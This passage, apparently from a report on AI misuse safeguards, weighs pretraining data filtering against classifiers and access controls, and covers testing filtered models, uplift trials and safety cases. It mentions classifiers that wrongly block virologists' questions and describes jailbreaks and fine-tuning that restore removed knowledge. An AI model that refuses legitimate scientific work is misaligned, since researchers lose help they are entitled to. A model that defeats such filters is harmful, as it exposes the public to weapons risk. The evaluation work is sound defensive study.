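| Refusal training | Part of post-training | Repeat some post-training | Unnecessary refusals |
| Deployment classifier | Added to every exchange it checks | Build and deploy an update | False alarms and slower responses |
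| Access control | Little | Change the rules or a user's permissions | Identity checks and exclusion |

*Position: The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (2026) rates the computing needs of pretraining filtering as "very high", compared with negligible to moderate for controls applied while a model runs. That rating includes training a new model from scratch, whereas O'Brien and colleagues' finding that their filter added less than 1% to training compute does not. Filtering therefore adds little compute when a developer is about to train a model anyway, but fixing a gap discovered afterwards takes a great deal, because the model has to be retrained.

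A developer can update a classifier within days, but closing a gap in a pretraining filter may mean repeating weeks or months of training. Unlearning is faster, but the Frontier Model Forum warns that people may be able to reverse it with modest effort. Removing too much is easier to correct, because the developer can continue training on some of the removed documents. This is a reason to filter broadly at first, if the developer has time to test the model and restore what it needs.

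Anthropic's classifiers block very little ordinary traffic but have raised many false alarms on advanced biology questions, so most people would never notice them, but a virologist might run into them every day. That virologist would also lose the most from filtering the training data. When a classifier blocks a question, the user at least knows it, and a vetted scientist can ask for an exemption. A filtered model may give a wrong answer without warning, and an exemption can't supply knowledge the model lacks.

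Access controls also have drawbacks. The Forum notes that identity checks inconvenience users, raise privacy concerns and may exclude people with good reasons to remain anonymous. Someone with a stolen identity may still get through. Monitoring a user's behaviour over time can detect a dangerous project spread across many harmless-looking questions, but it can also flag legitimate research.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls for shared filters to keep weapons-related content out of training data. Sharing would reduce each developer's costs and let small companies use definitions and classifiers they couldn't afford to develop. But if every company used the same filter, they would all miss the same documents, and someone who found a gap in one model could expect to find it in the others.

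### Testing a filtered model

A filtered model's low score on a test of dangerous knowledge is weak evidence of what a determined user could achieve with the model, because the user may be able to supply the missing knowledge. The developer has to test the model under conditions an attacker could create.

| Version tested | What the developer needs to find out |
|---|---|
| As released | Whether an ordinary user gets dangerous help |
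| Trained not to refuse | Whether the model lacks the knowledge or only withholds it |
| With search tools and scientific papers | Whether it can use knowledge that someone supplies |
| After fine-tuning on dangerous text | How much data and computing restore the knowledge |
| After fine-tuning, with search tools | What a determined person with the weights could achieve |

The last test matters most for open-weight models. No defence in *Deep Ignorance* withstood fine-tuning combined with information in the prompt, and testing each attack separately might not have revealed this failure. For a closed model, the fine-tuning tests show what could happen if someone stole the weights or the developer let customers fine-tune them.

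A developer also has to choose how to measure how much a model helps an attacker. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) lists three main methods: automated tests, red-teaming by experts, and uplift trials, which compare people who have access to a model with people who do not. Automated tests are easy to repeat, but they capture little of the back-and-forth in a real attempt at misuse. This is a serious limitation when evaluating filtering, because an attacker might spend days finding papers, showing them to the model and asking it to resolve contradictions.

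An uplift trial could measure the filter's effect more directly by giving three groups the same time limit and harmless tasks that require similar skills to harmful ones. All three groups would have a search engine, one would also have the filtered model, and another would also have an unfiltered model. Suppose 20% of people complete the task with only the search engine and 60% complete it with the unfiltered model. If 30% succeed with the filtered model, the filter has removed three-quarters of the uplift. If 58% succeed, it has removed almost none, even if the filtered model does badly on a written test.

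Such a trial, like an audit, still needs an unfiltered model for comparison, which is expensive. A developer who can't afford one could compare the filtered model with the search engine alone. That would show how much risk remains but not how much the filter removed.

### What a safety case can claim

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The aviation and nuclear power industries use them. The UK's AISI and its collaborators wrote an example for safeguards against AI misuse, to combine the results of separate safeguard tests into one argument that supports a decision about deployment.

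OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, proposes requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement-learning run continues. It treats full safety cases as an aspiration because new abilities emerge at each level of capability, which makes the rigour of aviation hard to match. The company already requires a safety review of both the model and its safeguards before a model moves from research to internal use, and again before release. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026), OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra when it needed more time to meet the company's standards.

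In a safety case for a closed model, a filter can support a claim about what happens when other safeguards fail. For example, a developer might claim that the filter would reduce the help with virology that a novice could get through a jailbreak. To support this claim, the developer would compare filtered and unfiltered models that do not refuse, giving both search tools. The developer could not use the same comparison to argue that the classifier works.

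A safety claim about a filtered open-weight model has to specify the attacker's resources. *Deep Ignorance* reports that training a filtered 6.9-billion-parameter model on about 24,000 biology papers, using 34 GPU-hours, did not bring it up to the level of its unfiltered counterpart. That result does not support a claim about an attacker with ten times as many papers, or about a much larger model. A safety case for the filtered protein models would have to state that anyone with public viral sequences and about $80 could restore the lost performance. The developer could not rely much on the filter, and would need evidence that the model was harmless even with its full abilities. In either case, the developer would have to revisit the claim as attack methods improve and new data becomes public.

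A safety case must also avoid counting the filter twice. If red-teamers attack the filtered model and get dangerous help in 0.7% of attempts, that figure already includes the filter's effect. Multiplying it by 70% to account for the filter again would give 0.49%, which is too low.

### How a filter can create false assurance

A developer who trusts a filter too much may weaken other safeguards. Suppose biologists complain about false alarms, and the developer of the closed model in the first example relaxes the classifier because the filter has already removed dangerous text. If the classifier now misses 10% of the attempts that beat refusal instead of 5%, the success rate with the filter is:

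20% × 10% × 70% = 1.4%

That is worse than the 1% that succeeded with the stricter classifier and no filter. The filter's benefit disappears once the classifier misses more than about 7% of those attempts. Relaxing the classifier might still be worthwhile to help legitimate science, but the developer could not call the result safer.

Using a filter to justify releasing weights, which AISI reports developers have sometimes done, can have a much larger effect. With the invented figures, publishing a filtered model instead of keeping an unfiltered one behind working safeguards raises the success rate from 1% to 70%, and to 100% once someone restores the missing knowledge. Open release may have benefits that justify some added risk, but comparing filtered with unfiltered open weights leaves out most of that risk, so the developer also needs to compare open release with keeping the model closed.
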